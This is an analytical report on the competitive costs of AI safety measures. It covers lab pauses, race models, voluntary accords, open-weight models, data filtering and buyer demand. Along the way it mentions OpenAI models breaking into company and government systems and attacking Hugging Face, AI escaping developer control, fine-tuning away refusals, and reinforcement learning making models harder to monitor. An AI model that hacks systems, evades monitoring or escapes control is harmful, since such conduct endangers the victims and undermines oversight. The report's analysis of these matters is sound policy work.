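The formulas in Gan's paper give a rough estimate of how much such losses matter. The two pauses lasted about 25 days in total. If a lab level with two rivals fell that far behind, its chance of winning the commercial prize would drop from 33.3% to 32.0%. Monitoring could cause a longer delay. If it added 20% to the cost of all of a lab's capability research, an 18-month takeoff would last about 19 months. Both figures probably overstate the losses, because OpenAI kept some work going during the pauses and does not monitor everything.

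OpenAI was still competing for the lead in November. ARC Prize, which runs the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3, confirmed that GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model to score 100%, though with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. On the standard setup, Astra scored 70.3% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79%, according to two of thezvi's posts from that month, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

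These scores show that OpenAI remained competitive despite the pauses, but they do not rule out that the pauses hurt its position. Nobody knows what OpenAI would have released by November without the pauses, or how many customers chose a rival while GPT-6.1 was on hold. OpenAI itself says that pausing hurt it competitively.

### Attempts to bind everyone

Leaders of AI companies have argued that developers should slow down together. In February, the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind suggested that no single company could slow down without help from regulators. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, returned to the subject in an essay on September 12. OpenAI says it will work with other frontier developers on common standards, with or without government support, and will press for international agreement on when and how development should slow or stop.

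On September 29, the day after OpenAI delayed GPT-6.1, President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company agreed to monitor the abilities and alignment of its models, have an internal team make sure these controls work, bring in an independent auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee the results. The companies will also meet regularly to set safety standards.

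The accord is voluntary. It includes no penalties for companies that break it, no limits on speed and no duty to publish audit results, though according to the text, it may make sense to turn the steps into law later.

Gan finds that the accord would not slow the race in the model, because each lab still gains as much as before by arriving early. Audits could still reduce the danger by making safety research more productive, but labs would respond by developing AI faster. If safety research became 25% more productive and labs kept their old pace, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%. In the model, labs instead raise the share of computing they spend on capability research from 50% to 61%, and the probability falls only to 66%. In the cases Gan tested with more productive safety research, faster development cancelled 26% to 34% of the benefit.

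Making the four layers compulsory would not change this, because each company could still choose its own speed. A voluntary promise to slow down would not last, because any lab that broke it would gain. In the same model, a binding rule that delayed the end of the takeoff by only 12 months would cut the probability of catastrophe to 47%, which is lower than one lab can achieve by almost stopping its capability research while the others keep racing.

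Gan's model can't show how well the audits would work, and it leaves out a benefit they might have. Anthropic promises to delay if it has strong evidence that its competitors are careful, and independent audits of those competitors could supply that evidence. But Anthropic would have to see the results, and the accord does not require companies to share them with rivals.

On November 30 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, proposed a kind of speed limit for AI development. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), developers would agree on how far AI may exceed human abilities, and would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The limits would rise as people became more capable and more confident in the safeguards. OpenAI wants the first check to test how well people can monitor a model, but it has not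 said where the limit should be or what would count as passing.

OpenAI suggested using perplexity, together with other tests, to judge when a model has reached a limit. Models that predict text better tend to do more reasoning without writing it down, so a limit on perplexity might help keep them easier to monitor.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. Limiting perplexity would also push developers towards more reinforcement learning. That would be a problem for a proposal that begins with monitoring, because reinforcement learning can make models harder to monitor.

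The exchange shows that rivals are willing to share measurements, which costs them little. Neither company has promised to stop at a particular number.

### Do calls for restraint protect the leaders?

When the leading companies ask for limits, people naturally suspect them of wanting to keep out smaller competitors. In October 2025 David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser at the time, accused Anthropic of using fear to bring about regulation that would harm start-ups. Amodei answered that SB 53, a California AI transparency law that Anthropic had supported, exempted companies with annual revenue below $500 million. Anthropic's current policy also recommends sparing smaller developers unnecessary paperwork.

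The charge that companies propose safety measures to protect their lead is more convincing for some measures than for others. Audits and safety documentation have fixed costs that large companies can bear more easily than small ones, so they could protect the leaders unless the rules exempt small developers. A limit on capability affects the most advanced companies first and gives the rest time to catch up, so a company that wanted only to protect its lead would have little reason to propose one. But the choice of measure could still favour some companies, since a limit on perplexity, for example, would be less restrictive for a company that gets more of its models' ability from reinforcement learning.

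Regular meetings between competitors can also raise antitrust concerns. Gan distinguishes agreements on safety standards or the pace of research from agreements on prices or output. The model has no prices, so it can't show whether customers would gain or lose from a shared limit on research.

### Why OpenAI paused and Anthropic's pledge gave way

OpenAI paused work to find and close particular gaps, and it could restart each kind of work once it had done so. Anthropic's original promise could have required it to wait for security that nobody knew how to build. A company can estimate how far a pause of a few weeks will set it back, but it has much more reason to abandon a promise that might make it lose the race.

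OpenAI also had more to lose by continuing. Its models had already broken into another company's systems and entered government websites, and another attack could have brought legal claims or government action. The Commerce Department had forced Fable 5 off the market in June, which showed that it was prepared to act against a frontier model. In the adoption condition, these dangers increase both R, the regulatory losses a measure avoids, and A, the accident losses it avoids. Anthropic made its decision in February, before any of this, when it saw little prospect of federal action on safety.

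OpenAI's written policy probably mattered less than the incidents. The policy called for halting development of a Critical model until the company had specified adequate safeguards. In August OpenAI decided that Astra might be Critical. It paused some of Astra's training, continued the rest under stricter security, and released the model in September. Whether OpenAI followed the policy depends on whether Astra was Critical and whether the new safeguards were adequate, and OpenAI judged both itself. It also said it would revise the policy.

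OpenAI's decision to pause while Anthropic carried on suggests that a developer will sometimes accept a safety measure that sets it back, even when a rival does not. But a pause is temporary, and a company near the front can absorb a few lost weeks. The monitoring and isolation that OpenAI introduced afterwards are a harder test because they keep using resources. If a rival trains equally good models without them, OpenAI will have a reason to cut back on them whenever it needs more computing power, and outsiders may be unable to tell if it does.

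## Open-weight models as competitors without enforceable safeguards

OpenAI and Anthropic can change their safeguards because customers reach their models only through services the companies control. A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up that control. Anyone with enough computing power can run the model privately, adapt it to a particular job and keep using it indefinitely. Many businesses want this because they would rather not send their data to an AI company or depend on its decisions.

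### What publishing the weights changes

Published weights give customers a cheap alternative with fewer restrictions. A customer who dislikes blocked requests, identity checks or Anthropic's 30-day storage of customer data can switch to a model that has none of them. This raises L, the profit a closed developer loses from a measure, for any measure that annoys customers, whatever its purpose.

People who have the weights can also alter the model so that it no longer refuses requests, and run it where nobody monitors them. This defeats measures that work against the user's wishes, such as refusals, classifiers and account bans, but hardly affects measures the user wants. For example, a hospital that downloads a model has no reason to undo training that makes its answers more accurate or stops it from deleting files without permission.

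Finally, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* points out that once a developer releases a model's weights, it permanently loses the chance to improve safeguards as weaknesses emerge or to withdraw the model. Anthropic trained a new classifier for Fable 5 in less than three weeks and applied it to every customer. An open-weight developer could publish a corrected version, but anyone could keep using the old one.

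An open-weight developer therefore has to find problems before release. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes how OpenAI tried to do this in 2025 with its open-weight model gpt-oss. Researchers trained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, to see what a malicious user could achieve. The altered model still did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI rated below its "High" level for biological risk.

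Blocking misuse works only if every sufficiently capable model does it, because someone planning a cyberattack needs just one model that will help. But a bank benefits from a model that reliably avoids inventing figures, even if every other model on the market invents them. Open-weight developers have to compete on reliability like everyone else, whereas safeguards against misuse give most buyers nothing and protect the public less when a rival model lacks them.

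Some safeguards on open-weight models can be enforced, because many people use the models through hosting companies rather than on their own machines. A host can screen requests and turn customers away, but it can't stop them from going to another host or renting hardware.

### How close the open models are

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached each open model's score on a general index of ability. On December 3 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It scored 337, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best closed model, Fable 5.2, scored 368.

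Epoch AI, a research group, found that open-weight models trailed the leading models by an average of four months on its own index in the first part of 2026. They are further behind at hacking. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives the lag for GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. AISI tested GLM-5.3's predecessor.

| Ability | Open-weight model | Lag | Source |
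|---|---|---|---|
| General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days | Raschka |
| General, best US model | Amazon Ergo | 177 days | Raschka |
| General, average since January 2026 | Leading models | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months | AISI |
| Long simulated attacks | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months | AISI |
| Hacking overall | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months | Barry |

AISI's measurements show that open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind in hacking for most of 2025, and that the gap has since narrowed. The overall gap shows no such trend. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when it came out in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in early 2025, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in the summer of 2026.

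Public tests may also make open models look closer than they are. When Amazon (2026) released Ergo on December 1, it reported scores on DeepSWE, a common test of software engineering, and on private tasks from its own businesses that it had kept out of training:

| Model | DeepSWE | Amazon's private tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (open) | 77.9 | 58.6 |
| Ergo (open) | 74.2 | 65.4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (closed) | 71.3 | 85.3 |
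| GPT-6 Astra (closed) | 71.2 | 80.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (closed, older) | 60.1 | 40.8 |

The open models lead on the well-known test but trail badly on the private one, perhaps because developers tune their models to widely reported tests. Amazon chose the private tasks, but the result is unflattering to the model it was launching. Even so, both open models beat Opus 4.8, which answered Fable 5's blocked requests in June.

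Open models are much cheaper. AISI calculated that Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 on hacking tasks that both models solved every time. Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task, compared with $0.28 for V4-Pro, from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

Many customers have stayed with closed models that cost more than twice as much as open ones, although Leike feared that a 10% difference would drive them away. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan et al., 2026) puts Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion in August. Customers evidently don't regard the models as interchangeable, at least for the work they pay most for. Where customers do see them as interchangeable, a price difference this large leaves a closed developer very little room for a safety tax.

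There is no good figure for open models' share of total use, because companies that run them on their own computers don't have to report it. Cloutier and colleagues report that Fireworks, which hosts open models, processes over 40 trillion tokens a day. That is twice what OpenAI's programming interface handled at the end of March. This shows that businesses use open models in large volumes, but not that open models have overtaken OpenAI, since the comparison uses different dates and leaves out people who use ChatGPT directly. Most of the leading open models are Chinese, and the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* calls Chinese labs the global default for open-weight AI.

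### Safeguards in the Chinese models

Government testers found that the safeguards in these models did little to stop them from helping with cyberattacks. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused one of UK AISI's hacking tasks, but the refusals barely slowed the testing. In July 2026, AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Kimi K3. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the safeguards did not prevent K3 from trying to exploit software flaws or carry out attacks. Moonshot had not yet published the weights when the results came out, so this was a weakness in the model as the company offered it, not in an altered copy.

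K3 was still much less dangerous than the best American models with their safeguards switched off. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the strongest US models and 11 for GLM-5.2. It completed the attack once in ten attempts. In a test of exploiting flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, it never achieved the most serious outcome, running any code the attacker wants. The best models achieved this in about half the cases.

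Somebody who wanted help with hacking in July could choose a strong model that blocked many requests or a weaker one that blocked almost none. Some people have legitimate reasons to prefer the second. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself against an attack by OpenAI's models. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, argues that the tools that stop one attack can prevent millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, thinks this is overstated, because a criminal gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can.

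### Chinese computing and Chinese safety policy

Chinese developers have to compete with less computing power. Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026) estimates that one of China's largest AI data centres has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, which is in Tennessee. Huawei makes far fewer AI chips than the American company Nvidia, and its best chips use more energy than Nvidia's for the same work.

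The shortage of computing probably makes publishing weights more attractive to Chinese developers, because other companies then supply the computing needed to serve customers. It also makes safeguards that use extra computing harder for them to run, since they have less to spare. But the shortage has not kept Moonshot more than about three months behind on general ability, so closed developers would be unwise to count on it to give them a long lead.

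Chinese companies have begun to accept some safety costs. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026), an opinion column, cites an analysis which found that only 3.6% of 857 model releases from 2021 to September 2026 came with a published safety report. Since then, Tencent has released an 81-page report on its Hy4 model that includes independent tests of severe risks, a first for a major Chinese AI company. DeepSeek paid an outside assessor to examine whether V4 Pro could escape human control. Z.ai reviewed the security of GLM-5.3 and then published the weights in stages. Alibaba added new safeguards to its latest flagship and kept a more powerful version closed.

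Moonshot went furthest by reducing the hacking abilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which makes the model less useful to some customers. K3.1 Pro is still the leading open-weight model overall, so a developer may be able to accept some commercial disadvantage for safety and still compete. How strongly the example supports this depends on how much ability Moonshot removed and how easily users could restore it. If the reduction was small and few customers pay for that ability, it would be no surprise that the measure survived.

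The Chinese government is also paying more attention to AI safety. Its AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, released in September, covers the risk of losing control of AI, and officials have announced plans for legislation on the whole life cycle of AI systems. Thorbecke thinks the Communist Party has its own reason to care, because it doesn't want autonomous machines to escape its control. If enforced, a Chinese law could require developers beyond the reach of American law to add safeguards before publishing their models, but it wouldn't affect copies already downloaded.

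American policy has concentrated on closed models. The White House's voluntary framework for reviewing cyber risk reportedly does not yet cover open ones. Some US officials were reported in July to be considering a ban on American companies using Chinese open-weight models. Critics accused Anthropic of wanting such a ban to protect its business. Amodei (2026) denied this in *Our position on open-weights models* and called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. A ban would reduce the competition closed developers face, but it would not stop a criminal from downloading a model.

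### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Developers that want to publish weights safely need a safety measure that still works after release. One option is to remove dangerous material from the model's training text. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) tested this with knowledge related to biological weapons.

Their filter has two stages. A simple program searches each document for terms on a list, which a language model compiled from some 24,000 biology documents. About 92% of documents contain too few of these terms to be flagged and go straight into the training data. A small classifier checks the rest and discards those it labels dangerous. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and discarded every flagged document, a little over 8% of the total.

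Running the classifier took 0.83% as much computing as training the model. The share should be smaller for a larger model, because the computing needed for filtering is proportional to the amount of text, while the computing needed for training is proportional to the amount of text times the size of the model. For a model ten times as large trained on the same text, the share would be about 0.08%.

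The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on filtered text and some on unfiltered text. They then tested the models on biology that is harmless in itself but close to what a weapon-maker would need. On the harder version of the test, the filtered models did no better than chance. The researchers saw no decline in common sense, reading comprehension or general knowledge outside biology.

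The filtered models also resisted attempts to teach them what they had missed, withstanding 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times what earlier safeguards had withstood. Training on unrelated encyclopedia articles did not restore the missing knowledge, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a competing method that suppresses knowledge after a model has learned it. A business could therefore remove circuit breaking by accident while adapting a model to its own work.

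O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not many, since someone who can run a few hundred can usually run thousands more. They expect an attacker to have more trouble finding good training material. The dataset they used and its accompanying tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and the dataset contains nothing very dangerous.

A filtered model can still use dangerous information it is given, for example through a search tool. Circuit breaking helped, but no combination of defences withstood every attack. Filtering also seems to work better for facts than for behaviour, since other researchers found that removing toxic text sometimes made models easier to push into misbehaving. The models in the study were small and weaker than other open models of their size, and they answered multiple-choice questions instead of attempting real tasks.

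A later study is less encouraging. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, removed viral proteins from the training data of models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. This made the models worse at predicting the properties of viral proteins, with little effect on other proteins, and the loss was greater in larger models. But further training on the missing sequences restored the lost performance, and the computing cost about $80 even for the largest model. The two studies are compatible if filtering offers much protection only when the missing data is hard to obtain.

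The method also makes a model somewhat less useful to customers such as drug companies and virologists, who need it to know about viruses. Benchmarks of general knowledge don't measure that loss. A closed developer could give trusted customers access to the missing knowledge through a separate database, as O'Brien and colleagues suggest, but an open-weight developer can't control who uses its model.

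Even so, filtering comes close to meeting the condition that the low-cost claim sets for safety measures, and developers have adopted it. By August 2025, developers including OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic had said they filtered harmful material from training data. Maiwald and colleagues call filtering one of the most common safeguards for open-weight language models, and according to AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), developers have sometimes cited it to justify publishing weights. But in 2025 none of the developers that O'Brien and colleagues looked at gave precise details of what they removed, how much they removed, or how they tested the result.

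Publishing a model's weights lets outsiders test it for dangerous knowledge, and try to restore any that was filtered out, without the developer's permission. They can therefore check the effect of filtering the training data even if that data stays secret. A buyer, insurer or regulator that wanted to reward filtering could pay for such a test.

### Why full publication could slow a race

In Gan's race model, labs slow down if they all publish their capability findings at once, because none can then get ahead. They work from the same frontier, which advances with the average share of computing they spend on research.

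Sharing the frontier also removes the other reason for haste. When three labs work separately, each counts only a third of the danger it adds. When they share the frontier, one lab's extra research brings the common arrival date forward by only a third as much as if all three had done the same. Benefit and danger shrink in the same proportion, so the lab weighs them as the whole industry would. The average share of computing spent on capability research then falls to 0.06%, the same as under a common rule. Awarding the prize at random, without publication, would lower it only to 0.33%.

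Gan names three ways real releases fall short of this ideal. If a lab publishes late, it keeps a head start until then. If it keeps some research private, it can still gain by speeding up. Foreign rivals can also read what it publishes, a possibility the model doesn't account for.

Current open-weight releases are further from the ideal than that. Published weights let people use and alter a model but don't necessarily reveal how its developer trained it. The leading developers publish neither the weights nor the training methods of their best models, so they still gain from being ahead. In addition, Gan's hazard represents AI escaping its developers' control, not people misusing it. A rule that forced every lab to publish immediately might slow the race, but it might also give attackers each new ability as soon as anyone discovered it.

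### What a few months' lead is worth

A closed developer can afford a performance cost as long as its model, safeguards included, remains better value than the best open one. Amazon's private tasks give a rough idea of how large the cost could be. Suppose a safeguard blocked a fraction f of a customer's requests to Opus 5.5, and Opus 4.8 answered those instead. If the blocks fell evenly across tasks, the customer would do equally well with Ergo when

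85.3 × (1 − f) + 40.8 × f = 65.4, so f ≈ 0.45

If the blocked requests got no answer, f would be about 0.23. Both values are far above the 5% of sessions in which Fable 5's safeguards intervened at launch. But the open models already beat Opus 5.5 on DeepSWE, so a customer whose work resembled that test would have no reason to accept any blocking. The calculation also ignores price, and it doesn't apply to users such as biologists, whose requests a safeguard might block most of the time.

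If open-weight developers improve at the same pace regardless of when closed models launch, a closed developer that postpones a launch by 30 days loses about a third of a 93-day lead over them. For customers who mainly want help with cybersecurity, the lead is six or seven months, so the same delay uses up about 15% of it. The loss is smaller if open-weight developers catch up partly by studying or copying released models, because a later launch then delays them too.

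A developer can extend its lead by dropping its blocks on tasks that open-weight models can now do equally well. Open-weight models are four to seven months behind on hacking, so a block on a particular technique may be worth keeping for only about that long. The safety tax then applies mainly to the model's newest abilities, for which customers have no open-weight alternative yet.

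## Buyers: car crash ratings and safety claims for AI models

A closed developer can charge more than its open-weight rivals because its models are better. It can also charge more for a safer model, but only if buyers want safety and can tell which models are safer. Carmakers have faced this problem since the 1950s.

### Ford's safety package of 1956

In September 1955 Ford launched its 1956 cars with several features meant to protect people in a crash. Stronger door latches, a steering wheel that gave way slowly and a plastic-backed mirror were standard. Buyers could add seat belts and crash padding for $25, or padding alone for $16. Ford raised its advertising budget by 30% and set aside a third of it to promote safety. In January, with Chevrolet pulling ahead, Ford's managers decided to go back to promoting performance and styling. By late summer the advertisements no longer mentioned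 safety.

Ford's 1956 sales give little support for the lesson many people in the industry drew from its safety advertising, that "safety doesn't sell" (The Henry Ford, *1956 Ford Ad, "You'll Be Safer in a '56 Ford!"*). Ronan's *Seat Belts* (1979), a history written for the US Department of Transportation, reports that Ford's car sales fell by 25.5% that year, while the whole industry's fell by 26.6%. Ford's share of new registrations rose from 27.6% to 28.4%, even though General Motors (GM) had restyled its Chevrolets and Ford had hardly changed the look of its cars.

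Some Ford officials thought the campaign had sold about 200,000 more cars than they had expected. That is roughly 3% of the 6.1 million cars the industry made. If they were right, Ford's share would have dropped to about 25% without the campaign, but nobody can check that.

Sales of the optional features are better evidence. Buyers ordered padding on 45% of 1956 Fords and seat belts on 11 to 14%, depending on which of Ronan's figures one uses. By comparison, automatic transmission had reached 25%, tinted glass 6% and power steering 4% in their first years. Ford needed 1,000 belt buckles a day from suppliers that had been making about 50 a month.

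Ronan concluded that safety did sell. That slightly overstates the evidence, since most of these figures came from Ford, padding was cheap, and at least six buyers in seven did without belts. The more cautious account in Mac's Motor City Garage's *1956 Ford Lifeguard Design, Pioneer in Auto Safety* fits the figures better: Ford neither gained nor lost ground against Chevrolet, most buyers took little notice, and the company kept the safety features after the first year. Ford also supplied the belts and padding at cost, so it could profit from them only by selling more cars.

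The campaign did affect Ford's rivals. GM had planned not to offer seat belts but began offering them within months. Ronan also repeats the consumer advocate Ralph Nader's allegation that GM executives pressed Ford to end the campaign because talk of crashes would put people off cars altogether. If Nader was right, GM worried more about having to compete on safety than about safety failing to sell.

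Buyers in 1956 also couldn't tell a good seat belt from a bad one, and the industry had no agreed standard. When Consumers Union, a non-profit that tests products, tried 39 brands, two-thirds failed, including belts that Chevrolet and Pontiac offered as options.

### How crash ratings let buyers compare

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car safety regulator, began publishing crash test results in the late 1970s. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund, added its own ratings in 1995. Each tests different car models the same way, so buyers can compare them without trusting the manufacturers.

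The government later required new cars to show its results on their labels. Under the Federal Register's *New Car Assessment Program (NCAP); Safety Labeling* (2006), the label shows stars for frontal crashes, side crashes and rollovers. A model without a result is labeled "Not Rated", so a manufacturer cannot hide the lack of a score by leaving the space blank.

Carmakers fought the government ratings at first. According to the Consumer Federation of America (2019), an advocacy group, carmakers accepted them once models with good scores sold well, and most car advertisements now mention five-star ratings. The group believes the ratings forced manufacturers to build safer cars. That is plausible, but regulations and engineering changed over the same decades, so we can't credit the ratings with all the improvement.

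In a survey of 774 consumers, more than half said safety ratings significantly influenced their final choice of car. People may have given that answer because it sounds responsible, but economists studying other markets have found that published ratings do change what people choose. They have also found that sellers manipulate ratings or disclose only the good ones.

A rating helps buyers only while it separates good products from bad ones. The Consumer Federation of America complains of "starflation", because nearly every car now scores well on government tests that have changed little in 40 years. IIHS has introduced harder tests. In 2012 it began simulating a crash in which only a small part of the car's front hits an obstacle, and just two models in the first group tested earned the top rating. Among the small SUVs it tested the next year, only the Subaru Forester earned that rating.

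Even a good crash test leaves out the effects of a car's size, because testers drive the car into a fixed barrier. In real collisions, heavier cars protect their occupants better, but the extra weight can make the collision worse for people in the other car.

### Automatic emergency braking

Automatic emergency braking detects an obstacle ahead and brakes if the driver doesn't. The sensors and software add to the cost of every car but don't make it slower or less comfortable. The safety tax is therefore mostly a manufacturing cost, with very little loss of performance.

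In March 2016, 20 carmakers with more than 99% of the US market promised to make automatic emergency braking standard on nearly all new cars (IIHS, 2016). IIHS and NHTSA had negotiated the agreement. Each company had to install the system on 95% of the cars and trucks it produced weighing up to 8,500 pounds by the year ending in August 2023.

The companies also had to attest that their systems passed a modest test. In trials at 12 and 25 miles per hour, the system had to slow the car by at least 10 miles per hour in one trial or 5 in both. According to IIHS's *Automakers fulfill autobrake pledge for light-duty vehicles* (2023), this performance earned an "advanced" rating in the institute's original test.

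Updates from NHTSA and IIHS, along with CollisionWeek's *10 Vehicle Manufacturers Reach Automatic Emergency Braking Commitment Ahead of Schedule* (2020), show how the 20 companies progressed:

| Year of production | Progress |
|---|---|
| 2017 | 4 had made it standard on more than half of their vehicles |
| 2017–18 | 10 had fitted it to more than half |
| 2018–19 | 12 had fitted it to more than 75%, and 4 had met the pledge |
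| 2019–20 | 10 had met the pledge, but 5 fitted it to less than half |
| 2021–22 | 15 had met the pledge, and the others ranged from 70% to 94% |
| 2022–23 | All 20 had met the pledge |

IIHS expected the agreement to prevent 42,000 crashes and 20,000 injuries by 2025. It based this on its finding that braking systems with a collision warning cut rear-end crashes by half. IIHS helped to arrange the agreement, so it had some reason to favor a high estimate. Estimating the effect is also difficult, because careful drivers may be more likely to buy cars with such systems.

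Buyers probably explain some of the early adoption of automatic emergency braking. Tesla, Volvo and Mercedes-Benz had fitted it to at least 93% of their cars by August 2018, according to NHTSA's *10 automakers equipped most of their 2018 vehicles with automatic emergency braking*. Their customers could afford it, and Volvo had long sold its cars on safety. But having wealthy customers was not enough, because Porsche, Maserati and Jaguar Land Rover also sold expensive cars and were among the last to meet the pledge. Toyota, Honda and Nissan sold much cheaper cars and had fitted the system to more than half of them by 2018.

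The deadline seems to have mattered a great deal to the slower companies. GM went from 73% to 98% in the final year. Manufacturers had three more years under the pledge to include trucks between 8,500 and 10,000 pounds, and in 2023 GM had fitted the system to only 6% of those. Difficulty with heavier vehicles can hardly be the reason. According to IIHS's *10 automakers fulfill automatic emergency braking pledge ahead of schedule*, GM and Mercedes-Benz were both at zero for that weight range in 2020, and Mercedes-Benz had reached 100% by 2023. If GM's truck customers had been asking for the system, GM would have had good reason to move sooner.

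Ratings gave companies another reason to go ahead. The government's star ratings did not cover emergency braking, which critics complained about in ISHN's *Star safety ratings long helpful to car buyers now languish*. But IIHS had rated crash prevention systems since 2013, and Consumer Reports gave extra points to cars that had them as standard. Insurers had an interest too, since they pay for crashes.

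The prospect of a law could also have persuaded the carmakers. They knew in 2016 that NHTSA, the regulator they were negotiating with, could eventually require the system, and a voluntary agreement let them agree on an easier test. NHTSA did not propose a binding rule until May 2023, when 15 of the companies had already met the pledge, so the rule itself cannot have persuaded them. The proposed rule was far stricter than the pledge, requiring cars to avoid hitting another vehicle entirely at up to 50 miles per hour.

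The agreement also made it harder for a company to gain by leaving the system out, because it covered almost every competitor and the yearly updates named the companies that were behind. By contrast, the AI companies' White House accord covers only some developers and doesn't require them to publish their audit results.

### What business customers look for in AI models

The claim that safety measures must cost almost nothing depends on customers choosing models by performance and price. Leike thought customers could easily leave a developer whose model cost 10% more, but switching is harder than he suggested for businesses that have already built a model into their software. *Swapping AI models is easier said than done* (Marshall, 2026) reports an October survey of people who work on AI for companies with at least 100 employees. Of these, 47% said their company had replaced a model in a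 working system within the past year. Among those that had, 70% needed at least a few weeks of extra engineering, and only 13% found the change almost effortless.

Suppose that replacing a model takes two engineers six weeks, at $4,000 a week each, or $48,000. A company that spends $500,000 a year on its model would save $50,000 a year by switching to an equally good one that is 10% cheaper. It would need almost a year to recover the cost of switching, and better models might appear in the meantime. A company that spends $5 million a year would recover the same cost in about five weeks.

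Switching costs therefore help a developer with a safety tax mainly by keeping its smaller customers from leaving. They don't help it win new customers, who have no old system to rebuild. They also protect careless developers, since a customer who would prefer a safer model faces the same weeks of work to switch.

Price is becoming more important to some buyers. In September, 23% of the companies in VentureBeat's *VB Pulse AI Infrastructure and Compute Report* (2026) named the price per million tokens as a factor in choosing AI infrastructure, up from 11% in August, though part of that jump may reflect which companies responded each month. More importantly, 27% could not say with confidence which of their models were open-weight. Those companies are very unlikely to have compared how well each model's safeguards resist tampering.

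Companies do care about some risks, particularly risks to their own data. PYMNTS's *The Best Enterprise AI System Is One CFOs Are Allowed to Use* (2026) argues that contract terms on how long a supplier keeps data can matter more than scores on ability tests. This is demand for a kind of safety, but it conflicts with Anthropic's 30-day storage of Fable 5 traffic, since a cautious finance department would prefer that Anthropic keep nothing. Storing data to protect the public can therefore make a model less acceptable to customers.

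### Anthropic's growth

Anthropic is the obvious example of a company with a reputation for safety that has done well in business. Figures from Ramp, which manages companies' expenses and can see which AI suppliers its customers pay, show how fast it grew:

| | Businesses paying Anthropic | Businesses paying OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 16.7% | 36.8% |
| January 2026 | 19.5% | 35.9% |
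| April 2026 | 34.4% | 32.3% |

The January figures come from Ramp's *Anthropic's breakout month* (2026) and the April ones from Ramp's *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption*. Both sets of figures cover only Ramp's customers, count a small subscription the same as a large contract, and don't record why customers chose a supplier.

Anthropic's growth has a simpler explanation than safety. VentureBeat's *Anthropic finally beat OpenAI in business AI adoption* attributes much of the growth to one product, the programming tool Claude Code. Engineers were among Anthropic's earliest customers, and the company used their enthusiasm to reach other buyers. By February it was winning about 70% of direct contests with OpenAI for first-time business buyers of AI.

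The two explanations may overlap. Engineers don't want a programming tool that deletes files or lies about its work, so better alignment could be part of why they like Claude Code. Safety of this kind improves the product, so anyone who holds the low-cost claim would expect it to sell. Anthropic's growth is not evidence that businesses would pay for safeguards that make a model less useful to them.

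Anthropic did not put much emphasis on safety when it addressed investors. The filing for its share sale does warn that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought the company was playing down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, to sound like a normal business. Investors and customers want different things, but if Anthropic believed costly safeguards were bringing in customers, it would have had good reason to tell its investors.

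### A buyer that objected to limits

The US Department of Defense, by contrast, punished Anthropic for keeping safety limits by designating it a supply chain risk. Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract with the department in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The company's terms barred the military from using Claude in weapons that kill without human control or for mass surveillance of Americans.

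In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his staff to write "any lawful use" into AI contracts. On February 24 he gave Anthropic three days to accept a similar term, and it refused. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026), which follows the court's account, reports that Hegseth formally labelled Claude a supply chain risk on March 3. Three days later the Defense Department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

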